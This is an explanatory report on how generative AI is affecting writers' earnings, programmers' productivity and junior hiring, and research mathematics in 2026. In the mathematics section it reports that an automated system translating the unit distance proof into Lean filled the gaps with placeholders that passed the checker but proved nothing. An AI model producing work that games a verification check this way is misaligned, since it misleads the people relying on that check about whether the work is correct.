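Writers can lose work to AI while using it. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers. Of the nine who worked in marketing and writing, four said that AI was replacing work, and three of those four also used it. The group is tiny and the answers are self-reported, but they show why knowing that writers use AI isn't enough to tell whether they benefit from it.

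### What authors earn

The best sales data on books come from self-published fiction. Chakrabarty and his colleagues ran an AI detector over the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels sold on Amazon between 2023 and March 2026. The Chinese technology site ifanr (爱范儿) describes the results in *AI生成的书卖不动，却让人类作者更穷了* ("AI-generated books don't sell, but they make human authors poorer", 2026). In about a fifth of the novels, AI had written more than a quarter of the text, and these books earned 11.3 percent of the revenue. Books with no detectable AI text made up a little over 60 percent of titles and earned nearly three-quarters of the revenue, on average about twice as much per book as the AI-heavy ones.

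Even so, those books earned less on average. Over three years the number of titles grew about 38-fold, copies sold per quarter 19-fold and quarterly revenue 9-fold, so revenue per title fell by about three-quarters. Books with no detected AI text also earned less per title than two years earlier, so the decline isn't just the result of adding unpopular AI books to the average. The researchers call this dilution and present it as an association, not as proof that AI caused the fall.

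There are two reasons for caution. First, if the catalog starts in 2023 and only adds books, as the figures suggest, it would grow thirteenfold in thirteen quarters even if authors published at a steady rate. Older books also tend to sell less, which lowers revenue per title even without AI. Second, detectors miss most text from a model trained on one author's books, so some novels in the "no AI" group may contain AI text.

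Some people earned a lot with AI. Eight books under one pen name made $1.7 million before Amazon's fees. Of 385 author names that kept publishing heavily after their first AI book, 287 went on to publish even more per month. The romance writer Coral Hart told *The New York Times* that she had published more than 200 novels in a year under 21 pen names. AI text appears in about a third of new entries on the bestseller lists, according to IT之家's *AI挤压作家收入* (2026), another Chinese account of the study.

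Averages hide large differences between authors. Breed's *What the 2025 indie author income survey actually says* reports that 44 percent of the 1,346 independent authors surveyed by the company Written Word Media in 2025 said they earned $100 a month or less, and 8 percent said they earned more than $10,000. These figures are self-reported and don't measure AI's effect. The British novelists who said AI had already cut their income were also giving their own estimates, without supporting sales records.

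None of these studies covers publishers' advances or the pay of staff journalists. In its *AI and the Writing Profession Survey 2026* (2026), the ghostwriting agency Gotham Ghostwriters is asking journalists, authors and copywriters how AI has affected their livelihoods. However, the results are due in early 2027 and will again be self-reported.

### Which writers AI helps and which it replaces

The case that AI complements writers is strongest for those whose name or judgment customers want. Faster drafting lets them produce more, and nobody else can sell a book or column by them. A columnist who spends less time on first drafts could do more reporting, and a consultant whose clients trust her advice could publish more of it. The evidence is mostly indirect. Readers rate poems lower when they think AI wrote them, and books without detectable AI text earn more per title, but neither result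 shows that AI has raised a trusted author's income.

The case for replacement is strongest for short commercial texts. Clients can judge these themselves, and most readers can't tell who wrote them. Platform records show the largest losses in this kind of work. Good reviews didn't protect writers, and the decline was still going on in 2026. Copywriters have better prospects if they run a whole campaign or answer for claims in a regulated industry, though they may then spend little of their time writing.

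Translation looks similar for ordinary texts between major languages. Legal and medical translators have more protection while someone has to answer for errors, and so do translators of languages that AI handles badly. In early 2025, the writers surveyed by Ivanova and colleagues rated chatbots 8.5 out of 10 for French, 4 for Yoruba and 2 for Nigerian Pidgin, with English set at 10. Few people rated each language, and newer models have probably narrowed the gap. Proofreaders and copyeditors were among the freelancers who lost work in Hui and colleagues' study. Editors who decide what to publish do a different job, which the freelance platforms hardly cover.

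Judging by the task list, generative AI probably complements journalists who spend most of the day reporting and replaces those who spend most of it rewriting. Whether reporters gain also depends on their publishers, since a newspaper that saves time on drafting can do more reporting or cut staff.

Self-published genre fiction authors face a growing number of competing titles. Some have responded by using AI to publish faster, which adds to the competition. New authors are in the weakest position because they have not yet built a readership.

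## Programmers: productivity, hiring and seniority

AI now does much of programmers' coding. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that Google gave that figure in 2026, up from 25 percent in October 2024. The company's developers review the AI-generated code. Google DeepMind, its AI lab, said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

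Both figures can be true because writing code is only part of making a change. A developer who asks an AI for a feature, rejects the first attempt and approves the second has written no code, but the change still needed a person. The 88 percent figure doesn't show how long that person spent on it.

### Writing code and the rest of the job

Making software takes at least five kinds of work:

- **Specifying**: finding out what the program should do.
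- **Writing**: turning that into code.
- **Reviewing**: checking that the code is correct and secure.
- **Integrating**: fitting it into the rest of the system without breaking anything.
- **Taking responsibility**: deciding when to release it, and fixing it when it fails.

If a hospital wants patients to book appointments online, AI can write the booking page in minutes. But somebody still has to learn that patients who need an interpreter also need longer appointments, check that nobody can see another patient's records, connect the page to the hospital's old calendar system, and respond at night if bookings disappear. AI can help with each of these tasks, but so far it has sped up writing code the most. In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, Boonstra (2026) reports that the bottleneck on her team at Google moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it.

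### Productivity, from Copilot to coding agents

The early trials tested GitHub Copilot, which at first only suggested code as the programmer typed. In 2023, Sida Peng and colleagues asked 95 professional programmers to write a small web server, and those with Copilot took 56 percent less time. Zheyuan Cui and colleagues then ran trials with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with Copilot completed about 26 percent more tasks, and the less experienced ones gained most. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much.

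METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since run two trials with more capable tools. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved 20 percent. They knew their projects so well that explaining a task to the AI and checking its answer may have taken longer than writing the code. Their mistaken estimates are a reason to distrust surveys that ask programmers how much time AI saves them.

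METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. This time AI cut the returning developers' time by 18 percent and the newcomers' by 4 percent, but both margins of error include zero. METR considers the figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

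A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts three of them to two hours each and the other seven to nine hours each, which saves 31 of 100 hours. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 7 of 70 hours, or 10 percent. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the real time savings.

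The newest field evidence covers far more people but isn't from a randomized trial. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data from 2022 to 2026 on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that complete a task alone.

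| Measure of output | What it means | Output after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Amount of code written | 17.3 times |
| Commits | Saved sets of related changes | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | Requests to add changes to the shared program | 2.5 times |
| Projects | Separate programs worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | New versions for users | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at each stage because the later stages depend more on people. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human work such as review. In a simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights for code and human effort,

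output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If both inputs start at 1 and AI doubles the code, output rises by 21 percent. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26 percent unless people also did more reviewing or AI took over some of the reviewing.

The study covers mostly public projects, leaves out most software that companies build for their own use, and measures quality only indirectly. Developers may also adopt AI just when they are about to get busier, although the researchers found no sign of this in the months before adoption.

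The small employment model's predictions depend heavily on whether output is measured in commits or releases. If developers work the same hours as before, 2.8 times as many commits means each commit takes 0.36 times as much labor as before, while 1.3 times as many releases means each release takes 0.77 times as much. With a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, the model predicts that employment falls by 40 percent using commits and 12 percent using releases. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment rises by 67 percent using commits and 14 percent using releases. The predictions based on releases are the better guide because customers can only use released software.

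### Demand for software and the official projections

Whether demand for software is elastic enough to create jobs is still disputed. TPRI (2026), a technology policy research group at Boston University, argues that it is, and says that earlier gains in software productivity were also followed by growth in the number of developers.

App store data offer little support for this so far. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces they studied, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. However, much software never reaches an app store. About a third of American coders work in an industry dominated by contract software firms, and a company that can now afford a custom inventory system adds to demand without publishing an app. Estimates from freelance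 job posts for software range from a large fall to no clear change, so they don't settle the question either.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment to fall 6 percent over ten years for computer programmers and to grow 10 percent, or only about 1 percent a year, for the much larger group of developers and testers.

Crane and Soto (2026), two Federal Reserve economists, combined ten occupations that rely heavily on programming, with about 5.7 million jobs in total. In *AI and Coder Employment*, they found that employment in this group grew by about 4.9 percent a year before ChatGPT's release and by about 1 percent a year afterward. The group also includes database administrators and some scientists, so it doesn't match the Bureau's exactly. Even so, the official projection for developers looks more like a continuation of the recent slow growth than a return to the earlier pace.

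Crane and Soto then asked how much of the slowdown came from the industries where coders work. Suppose half of an occupation's workers are in banking, which grows by 2 percent, and half are in software, which shrinks by 4 percent. If each industry kept the same mix of occupations, the occupation would shrink by 1 percent. If it actually shrinks by 5 percent, the other four points are specific to the occupation. For coders, this occupation-specific slowdown is about three percentage points a year, or roughly 500,000 fewer jobs after three years.

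Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI destroyed 500,000 jobs, because many of those people would have found other work and the method can't identify the cause. The result also lost statistical significance in about half of their tests when they used broader or narrower definitions of a coder. The pay data showed no break in 2022.

### Young developers and junior hiring

Total employment can hide a change in who gets hired. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million workers a month through records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace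 with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The 19 percent figure covers all exposed occupations, from accountants to receptionists, not just programmers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the study monthly, charts software developers separately. In July 2026, it showed large declines since ChatGPT's release for developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth for older ones. According to a newsletter by Sivan, the 2025 edition of the study found a 20 percent fall for the youngest developers between October 2022 and July 2025.

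Companies mostly reduced their number of young workers by hiring fewer of them rather than by firing them. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing companies. They used online résumés of about 65 million American workers and counted a company as an AI adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 of about 281,000 companies had done so. After six quarters, junior employment at these companies was about 9 percent lower than at the others, while senior employment continued on its earlier trend. The result held when they compared juniors with seniors in the same company and quarter, so a slump that affected both groups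 equally can't explain it.

Adopters employ about 16 percent of the workers in these data. If they employ the same share of juniors, a 9 percent fall in junior jobs at those companies amounts to about 1.4 percent of all junior jobs. The real effect could be larger, because companies whose staff use AI count as non-adopters if they haven't posted such a job advertisement. The study covers all occupations, but the fall was concentrated in those most exposed to AI.

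The decline in junior hiring began in early 2023, even though AI was far less useful then than it is now. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that companies stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If those expectations were too high, hiring could recover. But the early start also fits explanations unrelated to AI.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing the change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, allowing for different characteristics of the occupations.

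| What they allowed for | Gap in employment growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 |
| All three together | −8.0 |

The last estimate has a margin of error from about −19 to +3, so it is compatible with no gap. Most of the drop comes from adjusting for education, and how to interpret that is disputed. If the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared, the adjustment removes a source of bias. But AI is especially good at the documented, textbook knowledge that colleges teach, so the adjustment may instead remove part of AI's effect.

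**Interest rates.** Frank and colleagues showed that unemployment risk in exposed jobs rose along with interest rates before ChatGPT was released. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) argues that rates don't explain why entry-level hiring in particular suffered. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked. But the paper's test of sensitivity to interest rates is weak for programmers because it relies on data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make physical goods.

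**Over-hiring.** Crane and Soto report that employment in software publishing grew by about 10 percent a year during the pandemic and hardly at all after ChatGPT's release. Advertisements for developers fell by more than half in 2022 and 2023, before coding agents were in wide use, and then stayed mostly flat. Programming-heavy industries as a whole now employ about as many people as their pre-pandemic growth would predict, which suggests the slump was partly a correction for over-hiring. A 2022 tax change that made companies spread the deduction for software development over several years may also have discouraged hiring.

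A correction after the pandemic hiring boom doesn't easily explain why coders became a smaller share of the staff within each industry. Nor does it explain the wider fall among young workers, which is almost the same when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations. In their data, young workers in the most exposed jobs gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed early in the pandemic and then lost about 30, which left them about 17 points below their relative position before the pandemic.

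Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounted for most of the apparent effect of AI exposure on junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The results may differ because of the data, or because the payroll study defined juniors by age while Lambert and Schindler defined them by the seniority of the job.

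According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, with the broadest set of controls the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and earlier declines probably had other causes. Crane and Soto's gap for coders also widened significantly only in mid-2024. The most plausible explanation is therefore that interest rates and over-hiring caused much of the slump in 2022 and 2023, and that AI has held back junior hiring since about 2024.

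Payroll records from one company's clients may also overstate the national gap between the most and least exposed young workers. In a large government survey, that gap was only about 2 points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data. But in professional, information and financial services, where many developers work, the gaps in the two sources are similar, at 21 and 23 points.

SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, reports that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. But official statistics assign unemployed people to their last occupation, so a graduate who never got a first programming job doesn't count as an unemployed programmer.

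### Whether AI complements senior developers

It is reasonable to think that AI is reducing demand for junior developers, though the evidence is not conclusive. Fewer have jobs, companies that adopt AI hire fewer of them, and the decline has continued after the other shocks faded. Computing students' worries about entry-level jobs therefore have some basis.

The evidence that AI raises demand for senior developers is weaker. Their numbers are growing, but experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI have done only about as well as those in other occupations. Hosseini and Lichtinger likewise found that senior employment growth did not accelerate at companies that adopted AI. If AI strongly complemented experienced workers, their employment should have grown faster in those occupations and companies. So far, the data mostly show that AI hasn't replaced them.

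Some evidence suggests a modest benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted occupations by whether people use Claude to do tasks for them or to help with tasks. Among workers aged 41 to 49, employment grew about 2.4 percent more for each standard deviation increase in the use of Claude for help. Among those aged 22 to 25, employment fell 8 to 10 percent for each standard deviation increase in its use to automate tasks. The researchers suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from books and complements knowledge they gain through practice, such as knowing which part of an old system will break if changed.

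After ChatGPT's release, base pay for developers aged 22 to 25 rose somewhat faster than for older developers, although the difference later shrank. This doesn't fit a simple reading of Autor and Thompson's theory, which predicts lower entry-level pay if AI takes over the hard part of a junior's job. Companies may have stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, which would raise the average for that age group. Base pay also excludes bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of a senior developer's income.

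Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) make a stronger claim about the profession as a whole in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. The employment data support their claim that AI hasn't replaced software engineers, but their prediction about the future depends on whether people keep the work of specifying and reviewing software and taking responsibility for it.

### Training the next senior developers

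Today's senior developers learned by fixing small errors and building simple features while someone more experienced checked their work. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that AI-exposed tasks are disappearing from junior job advertisements at companies that adopt AI. They found little sign that senior tasks are moving into junior jobs, so the juniors who are still hired don't seem to be starting with more advanced work.

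A cut in junior hiring would take years to reduce the supply of senior developers. Suppose companies hire 100,000 junior developers a year and 60 percent of them are still in the occupation ten years later. If hiring falls by 20 percent for five years, each of those five groups supplies 48,000 senior developers instead of 60,000. The shortfall begins ten years after the cut, when replacements cannot be trained quickly, and eventually totals 60,000 people.

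A single company has little reason to prevent this, because it pays to train beginners who can then leave for a competitor. Each company is better off if others do the training. A shortage of senior developers would raise their pay and might eventually make training worthwhile again.

There may be no shortage of senior programmers if AI takes over enough of their work. Companies that stop training programmers are in effect betting on that. If they are wrong, they will need people who can judge code written by AI when fewer people have learned how.

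Colleges could replace some of the lost practice. Jadhav and Danve suggest spending less time on the details of programming languages and more on designing systems and finding errors in AI-generated code. Students may still benefit from learning skills that AI also has. Frank and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses covered more of the material LLMs can handle found their first job faster, and those who entered highly exposed occupations started on higher pay. The course descriptions date from 2017 or earlier, so these courses didn't teach students to use AI.

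## Mathematicians: research, careers and what the scores missed

GPT-4 gave mathematicians a perfect exposure score in 2023, when AI models could not yet do research mathematics. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad (2026), who directs an American institute for computer-aided mathematics, recalls that he and his colleagues laughed at ChatGPT's answers to mathematical questions when it came out in late 2022. By March 2026, he expected that AI would soon prove theorems better than people.

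### Why the 2023 score was so high

GPT-4 based the score on task descriptions, and nobody tested the labels by giving the tasks to a model. Since nearly all the tasks are thinking, reading and writing, the score was closer to a forecast than a measurement.

The E1 label covered both work that AI could already speed up and work that it couldn't. In 2023, ChatGPT was speeding up the writing of press releases but was very poor at research mathematics, and both tasks were labelled E1.

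Models took about three years to match the label. According to *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026), Google DeepMind's specialized systems reached silver-medal standard in 2024 on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and general-purpose models reached gold a year later.

The best test on research problems is First Proof, in which mathematicians set groups of ten questions whose answers they know but have never put online. In February 2026, two commercial systems did badly on the first ten, while a Google DeepMind system solved six. Four systems using models publicly available by late May then tried the second ten. For seven of these, expert referees accepted at least one answer, and the computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per question. Twenty questions is a small sample, but First Proof records failures as well as successes.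 Tao (2026) points out in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that most other evidence leaves out failures, because people announce only their successes.

The scores also didn't reflect how large the speedup could become. In *Mathematicians need to act* (2026), Tasmin Chu, a PhD student at the California Institute of Technology, describes a proof she is working on. She thinks another mathematician who heard her idea would need three to six months to write it up, while a leading AI model would need perhaps $200 worth of computing. The E1 label covers both a task that takes half as long with AI, which still needs a mathematician, and one that a model finishes for $200, which may not.

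### The problems AI solved in 2026

Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count how many famous problems were solved each year. About three a year were solved from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 were solved in 2026, all with AI. The count is rough, since three of the 13 weren't yet on the list and one is a candidate theory of quantum gravity, which belongs to physics.

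The human effort behind these results varied widely. The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* reports that in July the start-up founder Dmitry Rybin asked ChatGPT to "do a breakthrough" on a hypothesis about network flows. He prodded it after each failure until it found a counterexample, which he then checked. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a comparison of the months of expert guidance behind the Riemann proof with OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt.

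Sometimes the division of labor is unclear. Howlett (2026) writes in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* that mathematicians used an "opaque combination" of OpenAI and Anthropic models to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

| Month | Result | What people did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart | Nine mathematicians checked the argument and rewrote it for other people | Park |
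| July | Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a widely believed claim in algebra | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude and announced it | Pagel |
| August | OpenAI's model constructed a non-sofic group, an infinite structure that finite ones can't approximate | Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom had written the two papers it connects, and then simplified the result | The Washington Post |
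| September | AI models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down | Mathematicians combined models from two companies | Howlett |
| November | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved a stronger Navier–Stokes result with AI | The two mathematicians led the work | Pagel |
| November | Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers | Alpöge guided Claude for months, and volunteers checked the proof | Torres |

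*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge released the proof on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. The written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof after four checks:

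1. The formal statement is the right one. Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several separately written checking programs accepted the whole proof.

Only the first check depends on mathematical judgment, and people did that work before the proof existed. AI helped with the others. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) ran his own checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

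Less famous results can be harder to check, because Lean's library may not cover the theory they need. Park describes a team that set an automated system to translate the unit distance result into Lean. The system filled the gaps with placeholders that passed the checker but proved nothing. A second team completed the translation, but only by assuming two deep theorems without proof. It took someone who knew the subject to distinguish these versions from a complete proof.

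The Lean checks also don't explain the Riemann proof. Nobody has read all of it, and Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who had proposed the four checks, said "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

### Explaining proofs and choosing questions

Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, thinks much of the profession's work will be in this gap. He divides problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. AI has sped up the first two. If the others stay slow, unexplained proofs will pile up, which Tao calls "proof indigestion".

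A rough calculation shows how quickly that could happen. Nine mathematicians wrote the companion paper on the unit distance result. If each of OpenAI's 377 October results also needed nine people, the total would be 3,393, more than the 2,400 people the US government counts as mathematicians. Most of the results would need far fewer, but nobody has hired anyone to do this work.

Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for proving something first and more for explaining, refereeing and organizing results. As a rule of thumb, he would not publish a result unless its authors could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. In his essay, he assumes for the sake of argument that AI will become very capable, and he says little about how many jobs there would be for mathematicians.

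Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, discuss jobs in *Mathematics of the Future* and think their profession is better placed than many other intellectual ones. They argue that even if human help with research stopped making much difference, people would still have to decide which questions matter, interpret the answers and teach. They concede that AI may eventually choose questions better too. Their case then rests on the purpose of mathematics, which they take to be expanding human knowledge and understanding. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) makes the same argument and attributes the fear of replacement to a mistaken belief that mathematicians exist mainly to prove theorems.

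Another argument that AI complements mathematicians rests on what it can't do yet. Schneier and a co-author (2026), in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, sort AI's results up to August into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. They say no model had built a substantial new theory to solve a problem, as experienced mathematicians do. Many of the people interviewed for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* were similarly hopeful. Yu Deng, who in July won a Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, expects people to supply new theories while AI fills in the technical details.

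This second argument may not last. Schneier and his co-author themselves guess that AI will gain this kind of creativity "sooner rather than later". Jacob Tsimerman, another of the July medalists, notes that people used to say the same about contest problems and then about research. Schneier and his co-author were writing before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results. Nobody can say whether the Riemann proof contains a new theory until somebody understands it.

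Explaining may not stay a human job either. Melanie Matchett Wood, who worked on the human version of the unit distance proof, told The Washington Post that the best models dwell on the easy parts of an argument and rush through the hard ones, but Tao expects them to improve. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) notes that Tao disclosed that his own published explanation of a new counterexample reported AI-generated thoughts. A mathematician with AI can explain more results in a week, so the extra explaining may not require many more mathematicians.

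### The case that AI replaces mathematicians

Chu thinks AI will become better than people at proving theorems, perhaps within two to five years. Everyone who works on symmetric spaces, an area of geometry, has to learn the same difficult theory from scratch, while a model has to learn it only once. She compares mathematicians to weavers, who were well paid before mechanized looms, but she expects mathematics to survive as a profession in some form.

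Her main worry is training. PhD students usually start with manageable problems, such as extending a known proof to a slightly more general case. AI is now good at these, so a student's first results may no longer be worth publishing. Talented people would then leave because they felt they added nothing, and fewer people would understand research mathematics. Chu reports that Timothy Gowers, another Fields medalist, shares the concern but sees a possible way out. If students are instead expected to use AI to prove something it can't prove alone, they may find that standard easier to meet than the old one.

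Howlett writes that the old standard changed quickly, and that a few months before July a result like the Jacobian counterexample would have been enough to win a young mathematician a tenure-track job. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that Ken Ono warned students at a talk in Berkeley in September that they might be graduating into a profession that "might not even exist". The audience was angry. Ono had left academia for an AI start-up, and *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), a guide for students, notes that people who work for such companies are heavily overrepresented among those who announce the end of human mathematics. The guide still accepts that it could become virtually impossible to pursue mathematics professionally.

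Despite their difference in tone, both camps expect a list of proved theorems to count for less. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) expects hiring committees to stop valuing work that machines do easily, and warns that progress in mathematics may not ensure the survival of mathematicians. *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026) expects committees to look for people who add to human understanding and communicate well. Etingof and Gerovitch would judge candidates more by talks, discussion and oral examination than by papers alone. These changes could help good explainers and hurt brilliant but inarticulate problem solvers, even if the number of posts stayed the same.

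Mathematicians' main collective response is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). A working group drafted it after a conference in Leiden and published it on June 2. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 3,000 mathematicians had signed it by August. It sets out five values: the certainty and insight that proofs give, credit and responsibility for named authors, arguments that anyone can verify, shared standards for judging work, and researchers' freedom to choose their own direction. The working group thinks that AI threatens all five values and that students and early-career researchers are most at risk.

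One of the threats is that institutions may start rewarding the use of AI for its own sake, which would distort hiring and funding and put researchers who lack access to the tools, or refuse to use them, at a disadvantage. Under the recommendations, authors would disclose AI use and take responsibility for correctness, and funders would support public laboratories independent of industry. None of the recommendations covers how many mathematicians a country should employ. Chu finds the declaration unobjectionable but too weak, and wants mathematicians to stop collaborating with AI companies for the foreseeable future.

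### Who pays for mathematics

AI that makes theorems easier to produce eliminates mathematicians' jobs only if someone was paying for the theorems. According to Avigad, academic mathematicians have jobs partly because some students choose to major in mathematics, but more because engineering, business and computer science departments need their students to take mathematics courses.

Suppose a mathematics department has 30 posts. Courses for other departments pay for 18, mathematics majors for six, research grants for four (mostly temporary researchers) and endowments for two. With these invented numbers, a change in demand for courses for other departments could affect the most posts.

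| Change | Posts lost |
|---|---|
| AI proves theorems almost for free, and nothing else changes | 0 |
| Funders halve research grants | 2 |
| Other departments drop a third of their mathematics courses | 6 |

In this example, the biggest threat comes from AI doing the mathematics taught in first-year courses for engineers, which it could do long before it could do research. Avigad thinks demand for these courses could shrink, since students can already hand their homework to AI and will have the same tools at work. Etingof and Gerovitch expect teaching to last longer. They point out that excellent free lectures didn't empty university classrooms and that universities change slowly. Universities also usually can't redirect endowments given specifically for mathematics.

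Other mathematicians are paid for applied work. Etingof and Gerovitch expect more of this work, including in AI safety. They also say that people who leave academia with a mathematics PhD have always found good jobs because of their analytical skills. But many of those jobs, such as programming, are themselves highly exposed to AI, which weakens this last point.

Some mathematics is also funded for prestige. Governments and donors have long supported pure research for its own sake, and AI companies now spend heavily on mathematics as an advertisement. Joshua Grochow, a computer scientist, told Coda Story that the companies are in effect claiming that a model that has solved mathematics can solve anything. Some mathematicians have gained from this. Tsimerman joined OpenAI to work on safety, and Alpöge works at Anthropic. But a few such jobs don't replace public funding, and the companies may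 have less reason to advertise this way once nobody doubts that AI is better at mathematics than people.

Public funding is more vulnerable because it depends on what officials believe. Understanding AI describes a White House report that argued for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study. Funders could cut posts on that reasoning even if Etingof and Gerovitch are right about what mathematicians are for.

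### Budgets, PhD places and hiring

American mathematics was already short of money. In 2025, the administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, and analysts estimated that mathematical sciences would lose more than 70 percent. Congress rejected most of this and kept the agency's budget roughly flat at $8.75 billion. By then, Park reports, the agency had withdrawn more than $14 million in grants it had promised to mathematics programs. The administration made its proposal before AI had solved any of the famous problems in Pagel's count, so those results can't have prompted it.

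The figures on PhD places are alarming but hard to attribute to AI. According to Park, George Washington University admitted no new funded mathematics PhD students in 2026, Harvard took fewer than half as many doctoral students as before, and Chicago said it would take 30 percent fewer. He mainly blames budget cuts and university restructuring, though he thinks the idea that machines can now do mathematics played a part. Three universities also can't represent the whole country.

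The effect of AI is clearer in Tsimerman's case. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* reports that he stopped taking graduate students because he didn't know how to guarantee them a research career. Turning students away has the same effect on the profession as a budget cut, whether or not his prediction is right.

A better test would compare mathematics with chemistry or physics departments at the same universities, which face the same budget pressures. If mathematics PhD places and job advertisements fell further than theirs after the summer of 2026, AI would be a likely reason, but it probably wouldn't be if all of them fell by similar amounts. The first full hiring season since the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results is still under way, so even good data couldn't settle the question yet.

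### Whether mathematical skill still goes with less worry

Ton's study of Reddit posts found that people in occupations relying on mathematics and problem-solving worried less about losing their jobs to AI. Her data end in 2024, when the best systems were still working on Olympiad problems, so mathematicians who felt safe then had judged the evidence correctly.

That finding is now dated, as one mathematician's change of mind shows. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cites an interview published in December 2025 in which Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medalist, described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription. After OpenAI's October 2026 release, he said he had cried and that the company had "annihilated my field of research" (Thompson, 2026, *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*). Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, also described enormous grief but said he felt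 exhilarated on some days.

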